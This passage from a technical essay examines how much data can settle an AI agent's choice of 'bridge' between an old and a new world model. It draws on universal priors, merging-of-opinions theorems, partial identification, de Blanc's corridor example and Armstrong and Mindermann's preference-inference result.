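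The theorem also allows exceptions with probability zero, such as the sequences on which two predictors of Solomonoff's type never converge. Sterkenburg states that every pair has such sequences, but the theorem cited for this, from Sterkenburg's 2018 doctoral thesis, is somewhat weaker. It says that for every universal machine there is some other universal machine, and a sequence on which the two machines' predictors never converge. Sterkenburg uses it in the thesis to correct an earlier statement, also by Sterkenburg, that any two such predictors are asymptotically equivalent. The proof adapts a construction from *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, in which Hutter and Muchnik built a universal predictor and a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for a source, and showed that the predictor doesn't converge to that source's probabilities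 on the sequence.

The two predictors' total losses stay close even on such a sequence, because each can keep doing better than the other in some rounds and worse in others, so the differences cancel.

Nielsen and Stewart warn against dismissing events of probability zero as impossible, since every particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero and one of them will occur. The warning is fair for the theorem in general, but the exceptions seem a minor problem for reference machines because they have probability zero under every computable source. In particular, no computable sequence is an exception, because both predictors converge to the correct next bit on every such sequence. Neth also treats the exceptions as an ordinary feature of Bayesian convergence theorems.

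### When one prior excludes what the other allows

Without absolute continuity, merging can fail on far more than a negligible set of sequences. Nielsen and Stewart determined what happens to any two priors P and Q, provided that Q gives positive probability to every finite string of data that has positive probability under P. We can always split P into two parts:

P = δ·Pᵃ + (1 − δ)·Pˢ.

Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ puts all its probability on an event that has probability zero under Q. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of P that Q can accommodate. Nielsen and Stewart proved that

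- with P-probability δ, dₙ tends to 0 and the agents merge;
- with P-probability 1 − δ, dₙ tends to 1 and the agents polarize.

No other outcome has positive probability under P. The agents can't, for example, settle into a permanent disagreement of 0.6.

We can see both outcomes with the two coins from before. Suppose the agent with prior Q is certain that the coin lands heads 75% of the time, while the agent with prior P gives probability one half to 75% and one half to 30%. Then δ is one half and the initial disagreement is 0.5. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, each toss provides about 0.64 bits of evidence against 75%. After 20 tosses, the agent with prior P typically favours 30% by thousands to one, while the other is still certain of 75%, so they disagree almost as much as they can despite seeing the same data. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the agent with prior P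 comes to agree with the other. In either case, the agent with prior Q was certain from the start that their opinions would merge, because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

Absolute continuity depends on which events the priors give probability zero, not on how close the priors are otherwise. Two agents who give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 may still merge. But if one gives it a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero, the first must give polarization a probability of at least one in a million. As Stewart and Nielsen note, Kalai and Lehrer had already proved that absolute continuity is necessary for merging as well as sufficient. The convergence reply therefore depends on no universal prior giving probability zero to a hypothesis that another gives positive probability.

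### Neth's dilemma

No program can compute a universal prior, which Solomonoff called a "gold standard" for induction systems. Its defenders usually answer that an agent can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth calls this the approximation reply and argues that it undermines the convergence reply.

Neth assumes that the approximation p is a computable probability measure. It must be computable so that the agent can obtain its probabilities in finite time. It should also obey the laws of probability, because an agent that violates them will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Putnam's argument from the previous section, which showed that no computable predictor succeeds everywhere, then applies to p. It yields a computable sequence D, the diagonal sequence of p, in which each bit has a probability of at most one half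 under p, given the bits before it (in a tie, we choose 0). The first n bits of D therefore have a probability of at most 2^(−n) under p, and the whole sequence has probability zero, whereas a universal prior would give it positive probability.

A different approximation p′ has its own diagonal sequence D′, and p′ can give D positive probability. In that case p′ isn't absolutely continuous with respect to p. If p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, for example, D is the sequence of all zeros. If p′ puts half its probability on all zeros and half on the fair coin, then after 20 zeros it gives a probability of about 99.9999% to the zeros continuing forever, while p still gives the next zero a probability of one half. More zeros will never make their predictions agree. The fair coin would be a poor approximation to a universal prior, but a better one would still have a diagonal sequence.

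The two approximations can come from applying two methods to the same machine or one method to two machines. In the second case, the influence of the reference machine may last forever. Nielsen and Stewart's result implies that some approximations even give positive probability to moving towards maximal disagreement.

Neth therefore concludes that defenders of universal priors can't use convergence to answer the objection about the machine's influence while using approximation to answer the objection about computability. If they recommend computable approximations, they can't count on convergence to remove the machine's influence. Guaranteed convergence for priors that allow every computable sequence requires accepting a prior that no person or AI system can compute.

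Sterkenburg accepts Neth's observation and strengthens it. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and a set of resource limits that make the predictor count as an approximation to that machine's prior. The advice to approximate a universal prior therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine.

### Can approximation and convergence be reconciled?

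We could guarantee merging by accepting only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. Neth replies that they would then all give probability zero to the same computable sequences. We would have ruled out some computable patterns before seeing any data, which universal priors were supposed to avoid.

An anonymous referee suggested another defence to Neth. An agent might hold the universal prior as its real opinion and use approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities, much as we use 3.14 for π. Then it wouldn't matter whether the approximations merge. Neth concedes that this would solve the problem if an agent could have an uncomputable prior. But it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. This objection isn't conclusive, because Neth leaves open what makes it true that an agent has a particular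 prior. Practical questions, such as which actions an agent will take, still depend on the probabilities it computes.

Finding a machine that is more natural than the others would also help, but Neth points out that we would still have to choose a method of approximation, and that this choice could have equally lasting effects. Subjective Bayesians can accept all of this because they regard a prior as an expression of personal assumptions. Neth is arguing against the claim that a prior can be universal or objective.

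I think the first of these defences is better in practice than Neth's reply suggests.

Suppose two agents share a fixed list of hypotheses and their machines affect only the weights. If every weight is positive, the agents' priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so their opinions merge, even though both priors exclude many computable sequences.

The machine has a lasting influence when it also determines which hypotheses an agent considers. Suppose each agent keeps only programs of up to 1,000 bits, and the shortest program for the true sequence is 950 bits on U but 1,050 bits on V. The agent using U can learn the sequence, but the agent using V has excluded that program. Unless another program it kept gives the sequence positive probability, the two agents polarize and the V agent's total log loss grows without limit. For an ideal predictor, the 100 extra bits would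 raise the bound on total log loss by at most about 100 bits.

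## What can data settle about a bridge, and what do they leave open?

The convergence results above concern forecasts of observations, so they apply to a bridge only if the choice of bridge changes what the agent expects to observe. This can happen when an agent that has adopted nuclear physics still uses its old chemistry for everyday questions, because the old laws are quicker to compute. To find out whether a lump will burn, it translates the lump's nuclei into atoms and applies the old laws to them. A bridge that translated iron nuclei into carbon atoms would lead it to expect nails to burn like charcoal, so seeing a nail in a fire fail to do so would be evidence against that bridge.

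Other bridges differ but always lead to the same forecasts. Data can't distinguish between these, so we have to choose using the simplicity rule, and the result depends on the reference machine.

### Which bridges the data eliminate

For a bridge φ, we can write the two-part code as

score(φ) = L_U(φ) + n·D(φ),

where the lowest score wins. L_U(φ) is the description length of φ on machine U, and n is the number of observations. D(φ) is the predictive mismatch, the average number of extra bits per observation that it costs to encode the data with forecasts made through φ instead of the true probabilities. The old laws are only approximately right, so even the best bridge may have a positive D. What counts is the excess over the best.

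We can add a crude bridge that counts every nucleus as carbon to the two readings of carbon from the first section, keeping their invented lengths. The crude bridge takes only 12 bits to describe in either language, but it has an excess mismatch of half a bit per observation. The other two bridges have no excess mismatch as long as the agent tests them on samples without carbon-14. The scores are then as follows.

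| Bridge | U, no data | U, a million observations | V, no data | V, a million observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every nucleus is carbon | 12 | 500,012 | 12 | 500,012 |
| Every six-proton nucleus is carbon | 41 | 41 | 45 | 45 |
| Only stable six-proton nuclei are carbon | 43 | 43 | 42 | 42 |

The crude bridge ranks first at the start on both machines. It loses first place after 58 observations on U and after 60 on V. From then on, the agent using U chooses the inclusive bridge and the agent using V chooses the exclusive one, and neither ever switches.

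The same thing happens in general. Let T be the set of bridges with the lowest D, and let φ_U be the shortest of them on U.

1. A bridge outside T can have a lower score than φ_U only if it is shorter than φ_U. Fewer than 2^(L_U(φ_U)) programs are that short, so there are finitely many such rivals.
2. A rival with excess mismatch e falls behind φ_U once n exceeds (L_U(φ_U) − L_U(φ))/e.
3. After the largest of these finitely many values of n, φ_U has the lowest score for good.

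The definition of D doesn't involve the machine, so agents with different machines arrive at the same set T. Within T, each agent picks the bridge that is shortest on its own machine, however large n becomes. Data therefore remove the machine's influence on whether the agent picks a bridge in T, but not on which one it picks.

This argument uses averages, and real data fluctuate around them. Prediction-equivalent bridges give every possible observation the same probability, so the fluctuations affect their scores equally and can't break the tie. But two bridges can also have the same D because they make different errors of the same average size. Fluctuations then move their scores apart and back together, and with independent observations, which bridge scores better can keep changing indefinitely.

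When the agent does study carbon-14, it learns how carbon-14 bonds and decays, and nuclear physics predicts both whichever bridge the agent uses. Forecasts made through the old model now go wrong with either bridge, because the inclusive bridge gets the decay wrong and the exclusive one gets the bonding wrong. Counting these errors could favor one bridge, but the result would depend on how the agent had divided its time between chemistry and measuring radioactivity, which seems a poor guide to what the programmers meant by diamond.

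The agent may also make all its forecasts with nuclear physics and use the bridge only to value outcomes. D is then the same for every bridge, including the one that turns iron into carbon, so T contains all the candidates and data eliminate none. Data can eliminate candidates only if the designers require that the old laws, read through the bridge, still forecast well.

Statisticians face the same situation in partially identified models, where many values of the quantity of interest fit the distribution of the observations equally well. Gustafson's *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* describes how, as the sample keeps growing, the investigator learns only the set of compatible values from the data, and a prior adds a probability distribution over that set. For bridges, the set is T, and under a universal prior the distribution over it comes from the reference machine.

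### Why the odds never move

The Bayesian version needs only one assumption. Let M be the new world model, and suppose that once M is given, the bridge makes no difference to the probability of any data:

P(data | M, φ) = P(data | M).

Bayes' rule then gives

P(φ | M, data) = P(data | M, φ) · P(φ | M) / P(data | M) = P(φ | M),

because the first factor in the numerator equals the denominator. The agent's probability for each bridge, given the model, is exactly what it was before the data arrived. This holds after one observation and after a billion. If the two readings of carbon are the only candidates, their lengths give the inclusive bridge a probability of 0.8 on U and 0.11 on V, permanently.

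*Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) uses a small example with three hypotheses and two possible observations to show which beliefs data can change. Hypothesis A gives the observation s₁ a probability of 1/2, while B and C both give it 1/3. Suppose their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A single s₁ changes them to 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08. The total for B and C falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but B is still four times as probable as C. If s₁ turns up in a third of a very long series, A's probability approaches zero, and those of B and C approach 0.8 and 0.2, which is still a ratio of 4 to 1.

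San Martín and González recommend treating B and C as a single hypothesis in such cases, because the data give no information about which is right. A forecaster loses nothing by this. The diamond maker can't follow the advice, because carbon-14 counts as raw material for diamonds according to one bridge but not the other. It needs some way to act on a difference that its observations tell it nothing about.

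Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about how serious this is. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*). His point was that an agent with a prior always has a posterior, whether or not the data are informative. Joseph Kadane held that identification is a property of the likelihood (the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data), and is therefore the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998), Poirier agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", since for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Lindley is right that the agent will always have a number to act on, but for a bridge that number only reflects the choice of machine.

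Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that in some models a prior can identify a parameter that isn't identified in frequentist theory, even without simply fixing its value. By the proof above, this can happen only if the prior ties the parameter to something the data reveal.

The simplest way for a prior to settle what the data leave open is to exclude the alternatives. San Martín and González consider observations whose average is the absolute value of an unknown number a, so the data determine the size of a but not its sign. If the prior gives negative numbers probability zero, the data determine a, but only because the investigator assumed the sign.

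No universal prior makes such an exclusion, since each gives positive weight to every computable bridge. San Martín and González also show that the prior affects what is identified only through the events to which it gives probability zero, and all universal priors give probability zero to the same events. So changing the reference machine can't turn an open question about bridges into one that data settle, or the reverse. It changes only the answer the agent gives while the question stays open.

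### How beliefs about a bridge can still change

The proof holds the world model fixed. An agent that is unsure which new model is right can still change its overall probability for a bridge, because

P(φ | data) = Σ P(φ | M) · P(M | data), summed over the candidate models M.

Suppose an agent is considering two theories of carbon-14: that it is a six-proton nucleus with two extra neutrons, or that it is an ordinary carbon nucleus with some foreign particle stuck to it. The agent's probability for the inclusive bridge is 0.8 given the neutron theory and 0.3 given the particle theory. If it starts out thinking the theories equally likely, its overall probability for the inclusive bridge is 0.55. Experiments that raise its probability for the neutron theory to 99% bring this up to 0.795, but its probability for the bridge given each theory stays the same.

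Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011) show in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* that a parameter's posterior can differ from its prior even when the parameter is unidentified. Economists who estimate models of the whole economy often take any such difference as a sign that the data were informative about the parameter, and Koop and colleagues warn against this inference.

One of their examples has three equations, for interest rates, output and inflation. The discount factor, which measures how much people care about the future, does not appear in the likelihood. But the economists also require the model to have a unique stable solution, which limits the possible combinations of the discount factor and the other parameters. As the data reveal the other parameters, the range left for the discount factor changes, and so does its posterior.

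*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes this indirect learning as common in practice. Lindley noted that data can provide a lot of information about an unidentified parameter if the prior strongly associates it with identified ones. New physical theories often provide such an association. For example, the equations of special relativity reduce to Newton's laws at low speeds, so anyone who accepts the theory has a good idea of how to translate the old velocities.

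Everything an agent learns in this way comes from the prior association between models and bridges. As the agent becomes certain of the right model M*, its probability for φ approaches P(φ | M*), which depends on the machine. With the earlier numbers, the agent using U approaches 0.8 for the inclusive bridge and the agent using V approaches 0.11. Each agent would see its opinion change at first and then settle, just as it would if the data were leading it to the truth.

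Koop and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two cases. The researcher simulates larger and larger data sets and tracks the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance). Precision grows in proportion to the amount of data if the parameter is identified, and more slowly, if at all, if it is not. An agent could run a similar check on its own bridge before anything depended on the answer. If its probability for the inclusive bridge stalls at 0.8 in every simulation, collecting more data of the same kind won't help it decide.

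### Agents who agree on every forecast

The merging-of-opinions theorem doesn't help either, because it covers only events that the complete sequence of observations would determine. Suppose two agents both accept M, but one gives the inclusive bridge a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. They assign the same probability to every possible sequence of data, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 in every round. The distance dₙ is 0 from the start, which means they already agree about future observations, but their probabilities for the bridge stay 0.8 apart.

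The two agents in the last section who differed by 0.8 about how a run of zeros would continue agreed as soon as they saw the continuation, but no round shows them which bridge is right. If we added "φ is the right bridge" to the list of events, the theorem would apply to it only if the agents could also observe something that eventually showed whether it was true.

None of this is a defect in the theory of prediction. Hutter says that the aim in that setting is to predict the next symbol well, and that identifying the true environment is of no interest. The problem arises when someone uses the theory to dismiss concerns about the choice of reference machine in a task that does require identification.

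### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's corridor gives an exact tie that you can check by hand. The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The tie is over which of the four old cells corresponds to the new middle cell.

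De Blanc looks for the bridge φ together with a map ψ that goes the other way, from old cells to new ones. (The paper writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, although it need not be a true inverse.) Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new tables of transition probabilities for action x, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observation probabilities. The two maps should make the following sum as small as possible:

Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

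Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the tables. To compute the first term, we translate a new cell into an old one, take a step in the old corridor, translate the result back, and compare it with a step in the new corridor. The third term does the same in the opposite direction. The other two compare what the agent would see. (The formula printed in the paper puts both maps around the observation tables, which produces tables of the wrong size, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

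De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced this bridge:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

De Blanc notes that translating a cell to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the cells at the ends, but cells 2 and 4 of the new corridor return to themselves with a probability of about 0.72, and the middle cell with a probability of only 0.28.

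The agent's original goal was to stand at the right-hand end. New cell 5 maps to old cell 4, so new cell 5 gets a value of 1 and every other new cell gets 0, as most people would expect. How the bridge treats the middle cell makes no difference to this agent.

Now suppose that the bridge has to name a single old cell for each new one. There are two obvious candidates. The left bridge sends the middle cell to old cell 2, and the right bridge sends it to old cell 3. They have exactly the same score, because the corridor looks the same in a mirror. Let R₀ and R₁ be the tables that reverse the order of the old and new cells. A step to the left is a step to the right seen in the mirror, so

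T₀ᴸ = R₀T₀ᴿR₀ and T₁ᴸ = R₁T₁ᴿR₁.

If we replace φ by its mirror image R₀φR₁, and ψ by R₁ψR₀, the terms for a step to the left and a step to the right swap, with their rows and columns in reverse order. Reordering doesn't change a divergence. The observation terms also keep their values, with the two end signals swapped. A bridge and its mirror image therefore always have the same score. Mirroring keeps the new middle cell in place and swaps old cells 2 and 3, so the mirror image of the left bridge is the right bridge.

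A direct calculation with the best ψ for each bridge confirms this, since both score 7.27 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An even split of the middle cell scores better, at 6.79, so de Blanc's criterion selects this compromise if probabilistic maps are allowed. I think this is a point in the criterion's favour, because the compromise respects the symmetry and requires no reference machine. But the advantage is only about 0.7 bits, so if a designer added description length to the criterion bit for bit, one extra bit for describing the split would outweigh it.

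The tie matters to an agent that values old cell 2. With the left bridge, the middle cell is worth 1, so the agent can pace between new cells 2 and 3 and occupy a valuable cell at every step. With the right bridge, the middle cell is worth 0, and pacing there is no better than pacing between cells 1 and 2. With the even split, the middle cell is worth about one half.

The agent can know exactly where it is in all three cases. The middle cell looks like its neighbours, but an agent that has walked two steps from the left-hand end knows it is there, and more walking would not make it more certain. It lacks a fact about which old cell the middle cell used to be, and the old model had only four cells.

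A simplicity rule would break the tie by convention. If we number the cells from the left, the left bridge is the rule "subtract 1 from every number from 3 upwards", and the right bridge is the same rule with 4 in place of 3. In a language with a shorter code for 3 than for 4, the left bridge is simpler. If we number the cells from the right, the two rules change places and the right bridge is simpler. The programmers' choice of counting direction would then determine whether the middle cell has any value. De Blanc requires that the labels of the states not matter, which rules out such tie-breaks.

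De Blanc's criterion compares two finished models and does not take the number of observations as an input. An agent that has walked the corridor a million times therefore faces the same minimisation problem as when it first accepted the fifth cell. Data can affect the result only by changing one of the models. For example, if the agent found that steps to the right sometimes fail, the new corridor would lose its mirror symmetry, and the exact tie would probably disappear. The agent would then be learning about the bridge through its beliefs about M.

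### Sensory bridges and the meaning of signals

Data can do more to decide between sensory bridges, because rival ones can differ in D. If one predicts Cai's colours better by some fixed amount per observation, enough observations will overcome any head start its rivals have. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger hopes for an agent that makes a quick Bayesian update after mistaken predictions of this kind.

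There are exceptions even here. One is the question of what an agent should believe about its own death, which is raised in the discussion beneath that post. A complete sensory bridge would include the physical conditions under which observations stop. The agent can learn about those conditions beforehand, for instance by watching what happens to others, but it can't correct its hypothesis after it dies.

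A more general difficulty is that observations test the sensory bridge and the model of the world together. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who watch the same signals, each either a or b, to learn whether the hidden state of the world is A or B. In the standard model, both people know how often each signal appears in each state, so they eventually learn the state and agree. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that both people are slightly unsure of these frequencies.

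Here is a version of their example with specific numbers. Ann gives state A a probability of 1/3, and Ben gives it 2/3. A signal is right if it is a in state A or b in state B. Ann is 99.9% sure that the signals are right almost exactly 75% of the time, and Ben is just as sure that the figure is almost exactly 76%. Each leaves 0.1% for the possibility that the figure is anything between 0 and 100%. Suppose that in an extremely long series, 75% of the signals are a.

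- Ann finds just what she expected in state A and becomes practically certain of it, with odds of about 100,000 to 1.
- Ben expected 76% in state A and 24% in state B. The series is so long that chance can't explain the difference, so he concludes that the signals don't work as he thought. If their accuracy could be anything, 75% is as likely in one state as in the other, and he goes back to his prior of 2/3.

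Ann and Ben now agree that 75% of future signals will be a, yet their beliefs about the state still differ by a third. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in this example the gap is at least about a third whatever the frequency turns out to be. At 76%, for instance, Ben becomes certain and Ann returns to 1/3, and at 60% they both keep their priors. Before the signals arrive, Ann and Ben are each nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

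Acemoglu and colleagues go on to prove that every standard model has this weakness. Whatever the two people initially believe, adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about the signals can keep their final beliefs substantially apart. The result matters for bridges because it holds even though hypotheses "A" and "B" give different probabilities to the data. The two people also satisfy the absolute continuity condition, so their forecasts merge. They can therefore agree about future frequencies, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, without agreeing about the state on which payoffs depend.

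But the theorem establishes this effect only for some kinds of small uncertainty. In the family of examples Acemoglu and colleagues analyse most closely, the outcome depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall off away from the expected frequency. Final disagreement shrinks to nothing as the uncertainty does if they fall off as quickly as in a normal distribution, but not if they fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that slow decline is natural for people who are unsure about their model as well as about the state. An agent in the middle of replacing its ontology is probably unsure about both.

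When the uncertainty is small and the standard model leads to agreement, the two people's beliefs come close and stay close for a long time before they separate. The early signals carry only coarse information, which both people interpret in much the same way. An agent with an uncertain sensory bridge may be able to do all its work within that period. A bridge that only carries values has no such period, because beliefs about it, given the world model, never start to converge.

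## How much can the choice of machine change the chosen bridge?

If an agent picks the shortest of several prediction-equivalent bridges, its reference machine determines which one that is, however much the agent observes. How much this matters depends on how far a bridge's length can differ between two machines. The invariance theorem limits the difference to a constant, but the constant may be large compared with the lengths of the bridges.

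### Two readings of "up to a constant"

Sterkenburg's point about the order of the choices implies that "up to a constant" has two readings. If we fix two machines first, the per-symbol difference in description length between them vanishes as a sequence grows. But we can also fix a single object first and then choose the machines, in which case the difference between its description lengths on them can be arbitrarily large.

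Even when we fix the machines first, more data shrinks only the difference per symbol. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes two universal priors that each give a weight of 0.9 to a different infinite sequence. Suppose the first prior favours endless zeros, while the second favours endless ones and gives endless zeros a weight of 0.05. As zeros accumulate, their probability approaches 0.9 under the first prior and 0.05 under the second. On a log scale, the gap approaches 4.2 bits, or about 0.004 bits per symbol after a thousand zeros. A forecaster can ignore this per-symbol difference, because both priors predict another zero with near certainty. But the first prior still gives the data about 18 times the probability that the second does, and this ratio never returns to 1.

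The second reading is relevant here because a bridge is a fixed object. An agent that compares two bridges uses the whole difference between their lengths, because there is no growing number of symbols to divide it by.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, are less worried about the choice of machine. They argue that it matters only for short sequences, and that an agent can lengthen a short sequence by putting its background knowledge in front. In the extreme case, this knowledge includes all of science, so the combined sequence is always long. They also describe a variant in which the machine receives the background knowledge as an extra input, so a description only has to supply what the knowledge leaves out.

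This answer works well for forecasts but less well for bridges. Extra input can shorten both bridges, but the remaining gap between their lengths still depends on the machine, so the input helps only if it shortens one bridge much more than the other. For example, a library that records how chemists came to define elements by their number of protons would probably shorten the inclusive reading of carbon. It would help because it contains information about people's choices, which an equally long library of star charts would lack.

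### A machine that favours one bridge

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows that the choice of machine can drastically change the probability that random input produces a given string. Take a string s of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no short program, so random input produces it with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller then defines a second machine that prints s when given the program 0. When given a program that starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is universal because it can run all the ordinary machine's programs, each with one extra bit. But random input produces s on this machine with a probability of more than one half.

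We can do the same with a bridge. Consider the bridge that counts six-proton nuclei as carbon until the year 2100 and never afterwards, and suppose it takes 60 bits on U. Let W be a machine on which the program 0 computes this bridge and every program that starts with 1 runs the rest on U. With the invented lengths for the other two bridges from before, we get:

| Bridge | Length in U | Length in W |
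|---|---|---|
| Every six-proton nucleus is carbon | 41 bits | 42 bits |
| Only stable six-proton nuclei are carbon | 43 bits | 44 bits |
| Six-proton nuclei are carbon until 2100 | 60 bits | 1 bit |

The inclusive bridge leads the one with the expiry date by about 500,000 to 1 on U, but trails it by about 2 trillion to 1 on W. An agent that used W would see no reason to preserve any diamonds beyond 2100, and nothing it observed before then would be evidence against its choice.

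Such a machine can affect the choice only between bridges that fit the data equally well, because more data would eventually outweigh any initial advantage the machine gave to a bridge that forecast worse.

Algorithmic information theory provides no obvious way to call one universal machine better than another, so it gives no clear reason to exclude W, even though W looks contrived and Müller agrees that machines of this kind are unnatural. The problem also arises with machines that aren't contrived. In the carbon example, a language with an instruction for counting protons and one with a list of stable nuclei were enough to reverse a lead of two bits.

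### How large a lead is safe?

For two given machines, U and V, we can calculate how much shorter one bridge must be than another on U to remain shorter on V. Let a be the number of extra bits that U needs to run V's programs, and b the number that V needs to run U's. Suppose bridge φ is m bits shorter than bridge ψ on U.

1. V can run U's shortest program for φ, so K_V(φ) ≤ K_U(φ) + b.
2. U can run V's shortest program for ψ, so K_V(ψ) ≥ K_U(ψ) − a.
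3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives K_V(ψ) − K_V(φ) ≥ m − (a + b).

If m is greater than a + b, φ is therefore shorter on V as well. The invariance constant c is the larger of a and b, so a change of machine can't reverse a lead of more than 2c bits. The factor of 2 is needed because the change can lengthen one bridge and shorten the other. In the carbon example, going from U to V lengthened the inclusive bridge by 4 bits and shortened the exclusive one by 1. This 5-bit shift reversed a lead of 2 bits. If the lead is smaller than c, we can call the pair a near-tie, and a change in just one of the two lengths may reverse the order.

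Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits. If we take c to be 200, the safe margin is 400 bits, or 50 characters of text at eight bits each. The phrase "but only until the year 2100" has 28 characters, so a rival bridge can add an exception of that length and still be within the margin. With constants of this size, a simplicity rule reliably excludes only rivals that are much more elaborate than the winner.

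The margin is safe only between the two machines for which we calculated it, and no margin is safe against every machine. For example, U needs at least 59 extra bits to run W's programs, because otherwise it could compute the bridge with the expiry date in fewer than 60 bits. The safe margin between U and W is therefore at least 60 bits, but the inclusive bridge led by only 19. If we had built a machine that favoured a longer bridge in the same way, U would have needed more bits to imitate it, and the safe margin would have grown along with the lead.

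### When the tied options are opposites

The two readings of carbon agree about nearly all diamonds, so choosing the wrong one might not matter much. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a case where the tied candidates are exact opposites. Their agent watches a person and tries to work out what they want. This is only an analogy to the bridge problem, where the agent already has a utility function and needs to translate it.

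Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for every state. They explain it with a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores how much the person wants each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the agent already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

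Now define the negative planner −p as the one that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the negative pair is compatible with the same behaviour. Suppose a woman makes tea every morning. She may like tea and be good at getting what she likes. Or she may hate tea and be so bad at planning that she always does the opposite of what would serve her. Both explanations give the same prediction for every morning.

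Simplicity doesn't distinguish the two pairs. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other, so their description lengths differ by at most the length of the code that adds those signs.

The argument needs an assumption about the language because, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, a language could be rigged so that the string 0 encodes the right pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. They list some basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, negating both members of a pair, and constructing a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. A language is c-reasonable if certain combinations of these operations never lengthen the description of a pair by more than c bits, and reasonable if c is intuitively small. This makes the result partly true by definition, but the requirement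 is modest, since practically every programming language can negate a number.

Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can still differ greatly in probability. If the double negation adds 10 bits, a universal prior makes the shorter pair about 1,000 times more probable. Whether the shorter pair is the right one also depends on the language. Suppose a language has a short instruction for finding the smallest number in a list but none for finding the largest, and its libraries record penalties instead of rewards. The shorter explanation may then be a planner that minimises some function C, which is low for tea. An agent that took C for the woman's reward function would conclude that she dislikes tea and is bad at avoiding it. A sign convention would have determined that conclusion, much as the direction of counting determined the result in de Blanc's corridor.

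The simplest compatible pair may even be wrong. One compatible pair has a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that returns π whatever the reward. Another has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in a reasonable language these degenerate pairs are among the shortest that fit the behaviour. They also argue, without proof, that any pair we would accept as a fair account of a person's wants and biases is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

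The potential loss is large. Any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. Applying an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Ties between opposites are probably rarer among bridges. A bridge that swapped diamonds with everything else would fail the requirement that the old laws still forecast well, because it would ruin the old chemistry. For a bridge to tie with its opposite, the old model would need a symmetry that swaps valuable and worthless states without changing its laws or the agent's observations. This could happen if the old physics had two kinds of undetectable particle that obeyed the same laws and the goal concerned only one kind, but few people would write such a goal.

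The remedy that Armstrong and Mindermann suggest does apply to choosing a bridge. They conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about preferences and rationality that it can't deduce from observation. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### Allowing only natural machines

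We could try to avoid machines like W by allowing only machines close to a standard machine U. For instance, we might require that U and each permitted machine can run the other's programs with at most c extra bits. By the calculation above, the bridge that wins on any permitted machine is then at most 2c bits longer on U than U's own winner. If c = 200 and U's winner takes 41 bits, this excludes every bridge that takes more than 441 bits on U. This usefully rules out absurd million-bit bridges, but the exclusive bridge, at 43 bits, and the bridge with the expiry date, at 60, are well within the limit. To guarantee that a two-bit lead survives, we would have to keep a + b below 2, which would exclude almost every machine except U.

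The condition also requires a standard machine to begin with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that the same requirement "just pushes the choice" of machine back to the reference machine. Similarly, we can't use Kolmogorov's figure to find out which machines are reasonable, because it was an expectation about reasonable machines, not a measurement.

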